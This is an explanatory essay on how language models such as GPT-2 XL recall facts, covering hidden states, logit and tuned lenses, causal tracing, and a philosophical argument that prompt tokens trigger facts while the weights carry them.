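# Trigger Tokens and Carrier Parameters in the Factual Recall of Language Models

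## How a language model completes a factual sentence

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Training adjusts the network until it predicts the next fragment well across a very large body of text, and the network learns many facts in the process. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model such as OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, continues with "Seattle". Researchers call this behaviour factual recall, and they want to know which parts of the computation produce the answer.

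The Space Needle prompt comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which treats a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer. The subject is what the prompt is about (Space Needle), the answer is the word the model should produce (Seattle), and the relation is how the two are connected (located in). An attribute is any property that the model associates with the subject, whether or not it is the answer to the prompt. "Tower" could be an attribute of the Space Needle, as "Seattle" is.

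### From text to hidden states

Before the model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, mostly English words and pieces of words. Unusual names are split into several tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men", "nea". Answers can be split too. When the right answer is "Washington", the next token may be only "Wash", and experimenters then count "Wash" as the answer. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that in answers of two or three tokens the first token takes more layers to settle than the later ones, so the first token is a sensible place to study recall.

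For simplicity, this section treats the Space Needle prompt as six tokens, one per word. The model looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector (1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL) per vocabulary entry, and adds a vector that marks the token's position. At this stage, "Needle" has the same vector it would have at the same position in a sentence about sewing.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters; GPT-J, the other model in many of these experiments, has 28 layers and 6 billion. Each layer produces a new vector at each position, and this vector is the hidden state. If x(i, l) stands for the hidden state of token i after layer l, then, leaving out some normalisation steps,

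x(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a(i, l) is the output of the layer's attention part and m(i, l) the output of its MLP part (MLP is short for multilayer perceptron). The layer adds to the old vector instead of replacing it, so a hidden state is a running total of the embedding and everything that the layers so far have contributed.

The MLP multiplies a vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

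m(i, l) = W_out σ( W_in ( a(i, l) + x(i, l−1) ) )

Only the index i appears on the right-hand side. The MLP at "Needle" works on the vector at "Needle" and on nothing else. (GPT-J runs its two parts side by side, so its MLP takes x(i, l−1) without the attention output. It still takes only position i.)

Attention is the part that mixes positions. Each layer contains several attention heads. For token i, a head scores every token j up to and including i, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and forms a weighted sum:

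head output at i = sum over j ≤ i of weight(i, j) · x(j, l−1) · W

The weights determine which states the head reads, and the matrix W determines what it takes from them. Adding up the heads' outputs gives a(i, l).

The model predicts the next word from a single vector, the hidden state of the last token (here "downtown") after the final layer. An unembedding matrix turns that vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

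### Why the subject comes first

Embedding, normalisation and MLP each process one position at a time, so only attention moves information between positions. The model makes its prediction at "downtown". Information computed at "Space" and "Needle" can therefore affect the prediction only if attention moves it there at some layer, either directly or through a token in between.

The channel also runs only from earlier tokens to later ones. For every token j that comes after token i, the model sets the score to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero. So the hidden states at "Needle" are the same in "The Space Needle is in downtown", "The Space Needle opened in" and any other sentence that begins with those three words. The model computes them without any information about which fact the sentence will call for. This order describes which states depend on which; in practice the computer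 handles all positions of a layer together. A prompt that puts the relation first, such as "The city that is home to the Space Needle is", works differently, because the states at "Needle" can then draw on "city".

The same restriction applies within the name. At "Space", the model has no access to "Needle", and the next word could just as well be "Shuttle" or "Station". Geva and colleagues point out that the last subject token is the only subject position that can attend to the whole name, which is why much of the experimental work concentrates on it.

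### Parameters and hidden states

The embedding table, the MLP matrices and the attention matrices are the model's parameters, also called weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same from one prompt to the next. Hidden states exist only while the model processes a particular prompt, and replacing "Needle" with "Shuttle" can change every hidden state from that position onward. Six tokens and 48 layers produce 288 hidden states of 1,600 numbers each, or about 460,000 numbers in total, compared with 1.5 billion parameters.

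A hidden state depends on both the prompt and the model's parameters. At layer 20, for example, it is the result of passing the prompt's embeddings through twenty layers of parameters. Finding "Seattle" in a hidden state would therefore not show whether it came from the prompt or the parameters. Determining that requires experiments that vary one while holding the other fixed.

### A supply of prompts

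Most of the experiments described here draw their facts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built from ParaRel, an earlier collection of facts with hand-written templates for each relation. Putting "LeBron James" into the template "{} plays the sport of" gives a prompt whose answer is basketball. CounterFact has 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects and some 34 relations, with about 645 records per relation. Each record contains the true answer, a false one for use in editing experiments, two rewordings of the prompt, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the true answer. If the subject is the Eiffel Tower and the answer is Paris, a neighbour might be the Louvre.

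Those twenty thousand subjects have only 749 different answers, so a model that ignored the subject and guessed a common answer for the relation would sometimes be right.

Experimenters also filter the prompts by whether the model answers correctly, so their results describe how recall works when it succeeds. Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue the templates for their main tracing experiment, and kept a text only if the model generated the correct answer before any other capitalised word. They then cut each text off just before the answer and sampled 1,000 of the resulting prompts. The model gave the correct token an average probability of 27.0% on these "known" facts, so a fact can count as known even when the model's prediction is quite uncertain. Geva and colleagues likewise kept only prompts that the model answers correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J.

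### Intervening on the model

A language model is unusually easy to experiment on because a researcher can change any number in it and run it again. The researcher can change the input, a hidden state or other internal value during the run, or the weights, and nearly always measures how much the probability of the answer changes.

The crudest way to alter the input is to delete a token. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, a token had no influence if deleting it does not change the answer's probability. Researchers can also swap "Space Needle" for another landmark, or add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, which garbles the name but leaves the rest of the sentence intact. If the probability drops, the answer depends on those tokens, but the drop does not show what they contributed. Noise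 also gives the model vectors unlike any it processed in training, so some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the name.

Activation patching overwrites a model's internal state, the vector at one position and layer, during a run. The replacement may be all zeros, an average over many prompts, or the state the model computed for a different prompt. Researchers can put a state from a corrupted run into a normal one to see whether the correct answer is lost, or put a state from a normal run into a corrupted one to see whether the answer returns, as causal tracing does. They can also leave the states alone and block the information passing between them, as attention knockout does by setting chosen attention weights to zero. Ferrando and colleagues warn that zeros and noise can push the model into states it would not normally reach, and that later components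 sometimes compensate for a missing one. A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is inactive.

A changed weight affects every later prompt, whereas an overwritten hidden state affects only one run. Meng and colleagues modify a single MLP matrix so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris, without changing the prompt. But an edit like this could just teach the model to output "Paris" after one particular sentence, or after any sentence about a landmark. CounterFact tests for the first failure with reworded prompts and for the second with prompts about neighbouring subjects.

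### Reading hidden states as words

Interventions show that a state matters but not what it contains, and a reader cannot interpret its 1,600 raw numbers directly. Researchers therefore usually project the state onto the vocabulary. The unembedding matrix, which converts the last hidden state into scores for words, can also be applied to earlier states. The blogger nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*, under the name "logit lens". The resulting scores show, in effect, what the model would predict if the remaining layers contributed nothing.

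Readings of GPT-2's intermediate states typically go from nonsense to rough guesses to good ones over successive layers. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, the states favoured "oreceptor" before they converged on the correct "oregressive". It is not obvious that intermediate states should be readable in this way, but nostalgebraist's explanation is that each layer adds to a running total, which tends to keep the vectors in the same coordinates from layer to layer.

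The method is approximate and least reliable in early layers. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, got no interpretable readings from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top-ranked word in more than half the layers was often just the input token. They also measured a systematic bias towards some words and away from others, of 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. One cause of these problems is that layers represent the same information in somewhat different ways, so the matrix made for the last layer is inaccurate when applied to early ones.

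Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer, a matrix A and an offset b, and applies the unembedding to A·x + b. Training brings the reading as close as possible to the model's final output. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the two lenses on 204,800 tokens in a twelve-layer model. After the first layer, the plain lens ranks the correct next token first 3.0% of the time and the tuned lens 9.0%. By the last layer, both reach 39.0%.

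Even corrected readings of early layers contain little information about the specific sentence. Using the tuned lens on Pythia-6.9B, Gupta and colleagues found that more than 75% of top-ranked words after the first layer come from the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, and that later layers replace about 80% of these. They interpret the frequent words as guesses that the model makes before it has much context. The lens may cause part of this pattern, because a lens trained to imitate the final output would also default to common words when the hidden state contained little useful information. Gupta and colleagues ran checks on the lens that they take to support their interpretation.

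For the Space Needle, a high rank for "Seattle" in the state at "Needle" in a late layer is therefore fair evidence that the state encodes the city, but the word's absence at layer 3 is almost no evidence that the city isn't encoded there. Even when a word can be read from a state, the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, classes the logit lens as correlational for this reason. Showing what the model uses still requires an intervention.

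### The missing answer

Garbling "Space Needle" will probably stop the model from answering "Seattle", because "is in downtown" fits any number of cities. The model needs the words "Space Needle", but they don't contain the answer. Neither word names a city, and someone who had never heard of the tower could not work out from the prompt that it is in Seattle. The parameters are identical in the intact and garbled runs, yet only the intact run yields the right city.

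## What it would mean for the prompt or the parameters to carry a fact

One could conclude from the garbled run that the subject's name carried the fact. But Meng and colleagues got the answer "Paris" by changing only the weights, so by the same reasoning the weights carried it. Both comparisons are sound, and each shows that the answer depends on whatever the experimenter varied. To choose between the name and the weights, we need a more exact definition of carrying a fact.

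A trigger is an input that selects which stored association the model uses, without containing the answer. A carrier is the part of the system that supplies the link between subject and answer, so changing it changes the answer to the same question. Replacing "Space Needle" with "Colosseum" in the prompt changes the answer from "Seattle" to "Rome", but only because the prompt now asks about a different building. If the carrier is changed instead, the model gives a different location for the Space Needle in response to the original prompt.

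### The argument

With these definitions, the case for calling the prompt a trigger and the weights a carrier has four premises.

1. With the weights fixed, changing the subject tokens changes the answer.
2. Nobody could work out the answer from the prompt alone.
3. With the prompt fixed, changing the weights changes the answer to that question and leaves the answers to other questions alone.
4. The model reads the answer out of its weights and moves it to the last position of the prompt.

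Therefore the prompt selects the fact and the weights carry it.

The first premise is false for a model that ignores the landmark and always names a popular city. The second excludes prompts that state or imply the answer. If both premises are true, the subject tokens meet the definition of a trigger.

The second half of the third premise, that the change must leave other facts alone, is easy to overlook. Suppose an experimenter swaps the rows for "Seattle" and "Paris" in the unembedding matrix at the model's output. The model will now place the Space Needle in Paris, but it will also place the Eiffel Tower in Seattle and give the wrong word for every other fact whose answer is one of the two cities. The swap changes how the model outputs its answers, not what it associates with the Space Needle. If changing some weights alters the model's answer about the Space Needle but not its answer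 about the Eiffel Tower, that is much better evidence that those weights hold something about the Space Needle.

Even a selective change shows only that changing certain weights can change the answer. The unedited model may have produced "Seattle" through a different mechanism, which the new weights override. The fourth premise rules this out because it concerns what happens inside the unedited model. Later sections test all four premises against experiments.

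### A lookup table

A toy case shows what the premises establish and what they leave open. It has four landmarks (the Space Needle, the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum and the Brandenburg Gate) and four cities (Seattle, Paris, Rome and Berlin). Someone fills in a table by randomly assigning a different city to each landmark, regardless of real geography, so all 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible tables are equally likely. Someone else picks a landmark, each with probability 1/4, and a clerk reads out its city from the table. The landmark represents the prompt, and the table represents the weights.

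Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another in bits, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If A is the city, H(A) is the uncertainty about it, and with four equally likely cities H(A) = 2 bits. The information that X gives about A is the uncertainty that X removes:

I(X; A) = H(A) − H(A | X)

Let S be the landmark and T the table. Knowing only that the landmark is the Space Needle gives no information about the city, because six of the 24 tables pair it with Seattle, six with Paris, six with Rome and six with Berlin. So I(S; A) = 0. Knowing only the table also gives no information about the city, because each city is in exactly one of four equally likely rows. So I(T; A) = 0. The landmark and the table together determine the city, so I(S, T; A) = 2 bits.

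| What one knows | Information about the city |
|---|---|
| Landmark only | 0 bits |
| Table only | 0 bits |
| Landmark and table | 2 bits |
| Landmark, when the table is already known | 2 bits |
| Table, when the landmark is already known | 2 bits |

The fourth row corresponds to the first premise, the first row to the second premise, and the last row to the first half of the third premise. Real prompts are less tidy, since a name can hint at a country or a language. But the table provides everything the argument requires at this level, and the figures for landmark and table are still identical.

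### Dividing the credit

The most direct way to measure what a part contributes is to remove it and see what is lost. Removing the landmark loses 2 bits, and so does removing the table, so together they get 4 bits of credit for an answer that is worth 2. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that direct perturbations of this kind miss interactions between parts. The remedy they describe is the Shapley value, which comes from a 1953 game theory paper by Lloyd Shapley.

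A part's Shapley value is the average gain from adding it, taken over every order in which the parts can be added one at a time. Here there are two parts, the landmark and the table, so there are two orders. Whichever part is added first contributes 0 bits, and the second contributes 2. Each part is first in one order and second in the other, so each averages 1 bit, or half of the total.

This division is fair, but it is very little help in understanding what the two parts do. Any two things that are useless alone but sufficient together receive half the credit each, including the two keys to a bank vault, neither of which records anything. The division also doesn't depend on the size of the parts. With a thousand landmarks and a thousand cities, specifying the landmark takes about 10 bits and specifying the table takes about 8,500, yet the Shapley value still gives each of them half the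 credit.

It misses a difference between the landmark, which is an index, and the table, which holds the entries. The landmark identifies a row, and the word "Seattle" is written in that row. The clerk could replace all four names with catalogue numbers without losing any information, as long as the rows used the same numbers. If the clerk replaced "Seattle" with the name of another city, the table would list a different city for the Space Needle.

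### Whether an interaction can have a carrier

A critic could reply that this distinction is only verbal. The answer is a pure interaction, meaning it depends only on how the landmark and the table combine, not on either by itself. Asking which of them carried it is like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. On this view, saying "the weights carry the fact" credits only one of two equal contributors, perhaps because weights are large and permanent and so look more like a place to store facts than a six-word prompt does.

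The objection is correct if we are explaining why the clerk answered "Seattle" just now. The landmark and the table matter equally to that answer, and no calculation will rank one above the other.

The best reply distinguishes a fact from the answer to a question. The table pairs the Space Needle with Seattle whether or not anyone asks about it. Let L be the city that the table pairs with the Space Needle, regardless of which landmark someone picks. The table determines L, so I(T; L) = 2 bits. The choice of landmark doesn't affect L, so I(S; L) = 0. For all four pairings together, the table gives log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits, and the choice of landmark again gives none. The interaction between the table and the choice of landmark therefore disappears when we measure information about the pairing instead of the answer.

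Whether the weights carry the fact depends on what one is asking about. A critic could object that the landmark and the table play formally symmetric roles, since a table determines which city goes with each landmark and a landmark determines which city goes with each table. With the Space Needle chosen, for example, one table yields Rome and another Berlin. But facts about the world pair landmarks with cities, and nobody wants to know which city goes with which set of weights. It seems acceptable for the claim to depend on the question in this way, as long as nobody takes it to mean that the weights contributed more than the prompt to producing a particular word.

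A second machine shows why it also matters that other answers stay the same. The landmarks and the cities are each numbered 0 to 3, and the machine finds the city's number by adding a secret number k to the landmark's number, starting again from 0 after 3. If k is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, every figure in the table above stays the same. Changing k changes the city for the Space Needle, but it also changes the other three cities, and nothing in the machine corresponds to the Space Needle in particular. So k seems to qualify as a carrier only if we ignore the other answers.

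In the shuffled table, by contrast, the clerk can swap the cities of the Space Needle and the Colosseum and leave the other two rows alone. (The clerk has to change two rows because the table is one-to-one, but a real fact can change on its own because many landmarks share a city.) If a model's weights worked like k, it would be more accurate to say that they carry a rule that gives the answer.

### Triggering and structuring causes

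Fred Dretske, a philosopher of mind, drew a closely related distinction in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He asked how beliefs and desires can explain what people do when biology already explains how their bodies move, and he answered that there are two things to explain. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate the idea with a friend's garage door. The day gets warmer, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, current reaches a motor, and the door opens. This is a triggering explanation. A guest could follow every step and still wonder why the thermostat is wired to the garage door rather than to the furnace or the doorbell. Perhaps opening the door cools the house or lets the dog out, or perhaps somebody wired it that way as a joke. A structuring explanation gives the reason for the wiring.

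In general terms, an internal state C (the bent strip) causes a movement M (the door opening). The book describes the triggering cause as "the cause of the C which causes M" and the structuring cause as "the cause of C's causing M" (quoted in bij de Weg, *Dretske and the causality of reasons*). Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, gives an example from computing, in which moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

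Dretske wrote about animals, people and simple devices, so applying his terms to language models is an analogy, though a natural one. The subject tokens start a process that ends in "Seattle", and the weights are why it ends in "Seattle" rather than another city. The link in the lookup table is what Dretske would call C's causing M, and whatever fixes the link is a structuring cause.

Dretske allowed a structuring cause to be either the background conditions that let one thing cause another or the earlier events that brought those conditions about. These are the wiring and the electrician's work for a thermostat, and the weights and the training for a language model. The definition of a carrier refers to the weights, which exist when the model answers and can be changed then by an experimenter.

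Training is closer to Dretske's main example, in which a rat gets food for pressing a lever, but only when a light is on. At first, the rat's internal state that registers the light has no effect on its paw. As Lockery and Stich explain, the rewards gradually connect that state to the pressing movement because the state is correlated with the light. A similar account could apply to a model whose training text repeatedly places "Space Needle" near "Seattle", with prediction error in place of food.

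Bij de Weg doubts that the distinction between trigger and structure applies to human reasons. When a duke stands up as a queen enters, he must take the woman to be the queen, and after a rebellion he might hesitate. His past experience already affects what her arrival is to him, so for bij de Weg the arrival is not a triggering reason separate from a structure such as the duke's respect for royalty. Bij de Weg has no such objection in the case of the thermostat.

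A model with fixed weights is more like the thermostat, because the same tokens always lead to the same probabilities. Part of the worry still applies, since "Space Needle" can trigger something only because the weights convert the tokens into a state that later layers respond to. This is a good reason to use "trigger" only for the tokens, which the experimenter chooses before the weights act on them.

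Other critics accepted the distinction but thought it answered the wrong question. *Explaining Behavior* drew wide criticism on this point, according to *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003). Dretske had explained why a type of mental state causes a type of movement, but his critics wanted to know how the content of a state contributes to each individual movement. One could make the same complaint about carriers. Perhaps the weights explain why prompts about the Space Needle generally lead to "Seattle", but not why a particular prompt did. Researchers can investigate this in a language model by following a single run from layer to layer. The fourth premise is about single runs, so it needs evidence of that kind.

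### Causal specificity

The garage door can do only one thing, and the warm weather determines only when it does it. In a prompt, the subject's name helps determine which answer appears as well as when, because each landmark leads to its own city. Philosophers of biology have terms for this difference, which they developed largely to ask whether DNA is special among the many causes of what a cell produces.

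James Woodward, in *Causation in Biology* (2010), compares a radio's on/off switch with its tuning dial. The switch determines whether there is sound. Different positions of the dial bring in different stations, which makes the dial a more specific cause of what the listener hears. Calcott (2017), in *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction*, takes up Woodward's suggestion that specificity could explain biologists' distinction between permissive and instructive causes. A single protein can set off the formation of an entire body part. Biologists say that such a protein merely permits the process, because the details of the body part come from elsewhere.

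The subject tokens, at least, are not permissive in this sense, though the word "trigger" might suggest that the prompt is. They behave like a radio dial with thousands of positions. The decision to run the model at all would be a better candidate for a switch. The subject is a trigger because it does not contain the answer, just as a dial's position does not contain the broadcast.

*Measuring Causal Specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) uses mutual information, written *I* above, to measure specificity, and applies it to coding DNA and other factors in a simple model of how cells produce messenger RNA. Applied to the lookup table, with one factor held fixed while the other varies, the measure gives 2 bits each for the landmark and the table, so it cannot distinguish the index from the entries.

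Griffiths and colleagues also show that a cause's specificity is not well defined without a probability for each of its possible states. If all 24 tables are equally likely, the table scores 2 bits, but if the clerk uses the same table every day, it scores zero. Likewise, a language model's parameters score zero when a company serves the same model to all its users.

C. Kenneth Waters makes a related point in *Causes That Make a Difference* (2007). Many factors would change an outcome if they varied, but only some actually vary in a given population and account for its differences in outcome. Waters calls these the actual difference makers. Among matches in ordinary air, striking explains why some burn and others don't. Oxygen doesn't explain this difference because it is present for all of them, although no match would burn without it.

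By this standard, when a single model answers a thousand prompts, the prompts are the actual difference makers and the weights are like the oxygen. The weights are the actual difference maker when an original and an edited copy of a model answer the same prompt. Both verdicts are correct, but because the answer depends on which runs one compares, asking what actually varied cannot identify the carrier. The definition of a carrier specifies that the comparison is between different weights on the same question.

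There is a second notion of specificity that does distinguish landmark from table. Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, argues that the term covers at least two concepts and that most existing measures capture only one of them. The neglected concept concerns whether cause and effect correspond one to one. Variation of information measures this by adding up the uncertainty that remains in each direction:

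VI(X, A) = H(A | X) + H(X | A)

A perfect one-to-one relation scores zero, as when the table is fixed and each landmark corresponds to exactly one city. When the landmark is fixed, the table determines the city, but six tables are compatible with each city, so the score is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction* (2019) uses a similar measure together with mutual information to separate permissive causes from instructive ones.

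The trigger is the tighter of the two causes. The six remaining tables differ only in how they arrange the other three cities, so those 2.6 bits describe entries that this question did not use. The table scores worse because it stores several facts, while the landmark only picks one out and so scores perfectly.

### Inputs, components and training data

Neural network researchers usually discuss these matters as attribution, which means scoring the things that influenced an output. Zhang and colleagues divide it into three types. Feature attribution scores parts of the input, such as the tokens of a prompt. Component attribution scores parts of the network, such as neurons, attention heads or whole layers. Data attribution scores the training examples. They argue that all three use much the same techniques and differ mainly in what they score.

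The first premise is a claim about feature attribution. The third seems to be a claim about component attribution, but a high component score does not by itself identify a carrier. Zhang and colleagues class causal tracing as component attribution, but it overwrites hidden states, which depend on both the prompt and the weights. It can show that the answer depends on what happens at a certain layer and position. Showing that the link comes from the weights requires changing them or finding out what the layer added to the state it received.

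Data attribution goes one step further back, to the training examples, which correspond to the electrician in Dretske's example. The simplest method is leave-one-out: remove one training example, train the model again, and compare the outputs. This has the same weakness as removing the landmark or the table, because it ignores how examples combine. If a thousand web pages mention that the Space Needle is in Seattle, removing any one of them will hardly affect the model, so each page will score close to zero even though the model learned the fact from pages like these. The Shapley value would divide the credit among them, but computing it exactly for n examples requires a training run on each of the 2ⁿ subsets, so researchers rely on approximations.

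Attribution can also mean finding a source that supports what the model wrote. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call this corroborative attribution in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. One test they discuss is whether a reader could truthfully put "According to this source" in front of the statement. Contributive attribution identifies training sources that influenced the model to write the statement.

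A source can corroborate an answer without having influenced the model, or the reverse. A guidebook published after training has finished can confirm that the Space Needle is in Seattle, but it cannot have affected the weights. It helps a reader check the answer but does little to explain why the model gave it. Worledge and colleagues note that data attribution methods sometimes flag training texts whose content is irrelevant to the output. Such a text may help explain the answer without being evidence that it is true.

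Fact tracing, the attempt to recover the training texts that caused a model to produce a particular fact, involves both kinds of attribution. Worledge and colleagues describe a benchmark for this task, FTRACE-TREx, which tests whether methods designed to find influential texts also find the texts that state the fact. They also suggest that if a training text exactly matches the output and had a large influence on it, this could be a sign that the model has memorised the text.

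## How causal tracing shows that the subject tokens are decisive

Causal tracing tests the first premise by corrupting the subject's name and then restoring one hidden state at a time. Meng and colleagues used it on GPT-2 XL, running each prompt in three ways.

### Three runs

In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally. The experimenter saves every hidden state and the probability, P(clean), that the model assigns to "Seattle".

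In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space" and "Needle" before the first layer and leaves the other four tokens unchanged. The experimenter draws the noise for each number in the two vectors separately from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation three times that of the model's token embeddings. The noise is much larger than the usual differences between word embeddings, so little of the name survives. P(corrupted) is the probability the model then assigns to "Seattle".

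The restored run starts from the same noisy embeddings, but the experimenter replaces the hidden state at one token and layer with the corresponding state from the clean run. The rest of the computation then runs as usual, so the clean state affects the answer only if later layers use it. P(restored) is the probability of the correct answer in this run.

Two differences matter:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

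indirect effect of a state = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect measures how much the answer depends on the name, and the indirect effect measures how much of the answer's lost probability a single restored state recovers. Each of the 288 hidden states in the Space Needle prompt needs its own restored run. Meng and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten samples of noise for each prompt.

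Across 1,000 known facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. The paper reports this drop, the average total effect, as 18.6 percentage points. More than two thirds of the original probability therefore depended on the subject's name. Some of the remaining 8.47% probably comes from guessing common answers.

### An early site and a late site

Restoring the last token's state in a late layer recovers much of the correct answer's probability. This is unsurprising, because restoring that token's state in the final layer reproduces the clean output exactly. Meng and colleagues call this region the late site.

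The early site, at the last subject token in the middle layers, was unexpected. Restoring the state there at layer 15 (counting from 0) raises the answer's probability by 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. An appendix to the paper reports a smaller gain of 6.5 points, to 15.0%, at about this layer. The most effective layer differs from fact to fact, and restoring the best state at the last subject token for each fact raises the average probability to 19.5%.

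Meng and colleagues then restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, compared with only 1.6 for the attention outputs. Attention matters more at the last token of the prompt, where restoring its outputs in ten layers centred on layer 32 raised the probability to 16.5%.

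Some facts do not fit these averages. When the model predicts that Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters in Tokyo, the decisive state is at "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly matters. When it predicts where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive state is at "Madame", which suggests that the model was predicting the place from a French title rather than recalling a fact about her. In another prompt, no state inside the subject's name is decisive, and the model seems to rely on the word "performing" to predict that the person plays the piano.

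*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the experiment with the same settings and found no clear division into an early and a late site for many individual facts. The division did appear on average, but the MLPs also had a weaker effect at the late site. The pattern is therefore a tendency across many facts and cannot safely be assumed for any particular one.

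The Mitsubishi Electric example is consistent with the first premise, since "Mitsubishi" and "Electric" are both subject tokens. But the piano prompt is an exception, because its answer depended mainly on words outside the name.

### What a restored state contains

Restoring the state at "Needle" could bring back "Seattle" for two reasons. The state might contain only the identity of the building, which later layers use to retrieve the city. Or earlier layers might already have retrieved the city, so that later layers only pass it on. The indirect effect could be equally large in both cases.

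Meng and colleagues separated the two possibilities by stopping the later MLPs from responding to the restored state:

1. They ran the corrupted prompt and saved the output of every MLP at the last subject token.
2. They ran it again and restored the clean hidden state at one layer, as before.
3. In the layers after that, they replaced each MLP output at the same token with the one saved in step 1.
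4. They compared the resulting indirect effect with the ordinary one.

If the restored state already contains the city, freezing the later MLPs should only slightly reduce the effect of restoring it. If the state contains only the building's identity and the later MLPs have to retrieve the city, freezing them should remove most of the effect.

States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. In GPT-2 XL, the change comes at around layer 18. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports the same test on GPT-J, finds a large gap between the ordinary and frozen results that shrinks after layer 8, and identifies layers 3 to 8 as the important ones. It describes early attention collecting the parts of the name at the last subject token, and the MLPs then adding what the model associates with that name.

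A state restored at layer 2 has many more frozen MLPs ahead of it than a state restored at layer 30, and each frozen MLP adds an output that it computed from noise. The early states might therefore lose their effect only because more noise is added after them. As a control, Meng and colleagues froze the attention outputs instead, again with more frozen layers ahead of the early states, and found no similar loss.

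The control is only partly reassuring, because the other subject tokens are still noisy in the restored run. Attention at "Needle" would therefore bring in damaged information about "Space" even if it weren't frozen, so freezing it should have little effect. The MLPs take all their input from the restored position, so freezing them makes a real difference.

Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the answer depends on something the middle MLPs do to the subject's state. It does not show what they add, which might be "Seattle" itself or some intermediate description of the building. To find out, researchers have to read the states, as they do in studies of enrichment.

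### Why tracing cannot rank the tokens against the weights

Meng and colleagues used tracing to decide which weights to edit, so it is tempting to treat the early site as a measurement of how much the weights contribute. But the weights never vary in any of the three runs. Writing θ for the weights makes this visible:

total effect = P(answer | clean prompt, θ) − P(answer | corrupted prompt, θ)

The indirect effect also compares two runs with the same weights θ. Such a comparison can show that the name matters, or that one state passes on more of the name's influence than another, but it cannot measure how much the weights contribute.

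A restored MLP output differs from the corrupted one only because of the noise on the name, so the 6.6 points for the MLPs also measure how much of the name's influence passes through them.

Tracing also reveals little about the rest of the prompt. No run corrupts the embeddings of "is", "in" or "downtown", so restoring a component that processes only those words would have no effect.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses a different task to show how much the results depend on which words are corrupted. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Corrupting the second "John" led the researchers to miss most of the three attention heads that copy "Mary" to the output. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method found all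 three.

### Noise or another subject

Noise can lower the probability of "Seattle" without making any other city the answer. Replacing the landmark's name with another landmark's tests the first premise better, because the model should then output the other landmark's city. Zhang and Nanda collected 145 pairs of prompts in which the two subjects have the same number of tokens but different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of".

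GPT-2 XL gave the correct token an average probability of 49.0% on these prompts. The correct token's logit was on average 6.85 higher than that of the other subject's answer, which makes the correct token roughly 900 times as probable. Each prompt in a pair is the swapped version of the other, so changing the subject reverses this preference. The subject tokens therefore determine which answer the model prefers when the weights are fixed.

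The location of the early site is less certain. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at the last subject token, five layers at a time, after corrupting the subject with noise or swapping it for another. The effect of restoration peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise but hardly peaked with the swap. Across several window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with the swap.

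Their explanation is that the unfamiliar input disrupts parts of the computation unrelated to the missing information. They found some evidence for this in the John and Mary task. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the name give "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. After noise on the second "John", these heads split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). After a swap, they keep their normal pattern with the names reversed. Restoring the heads that guide them fully recovers the preference for "Mary" after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

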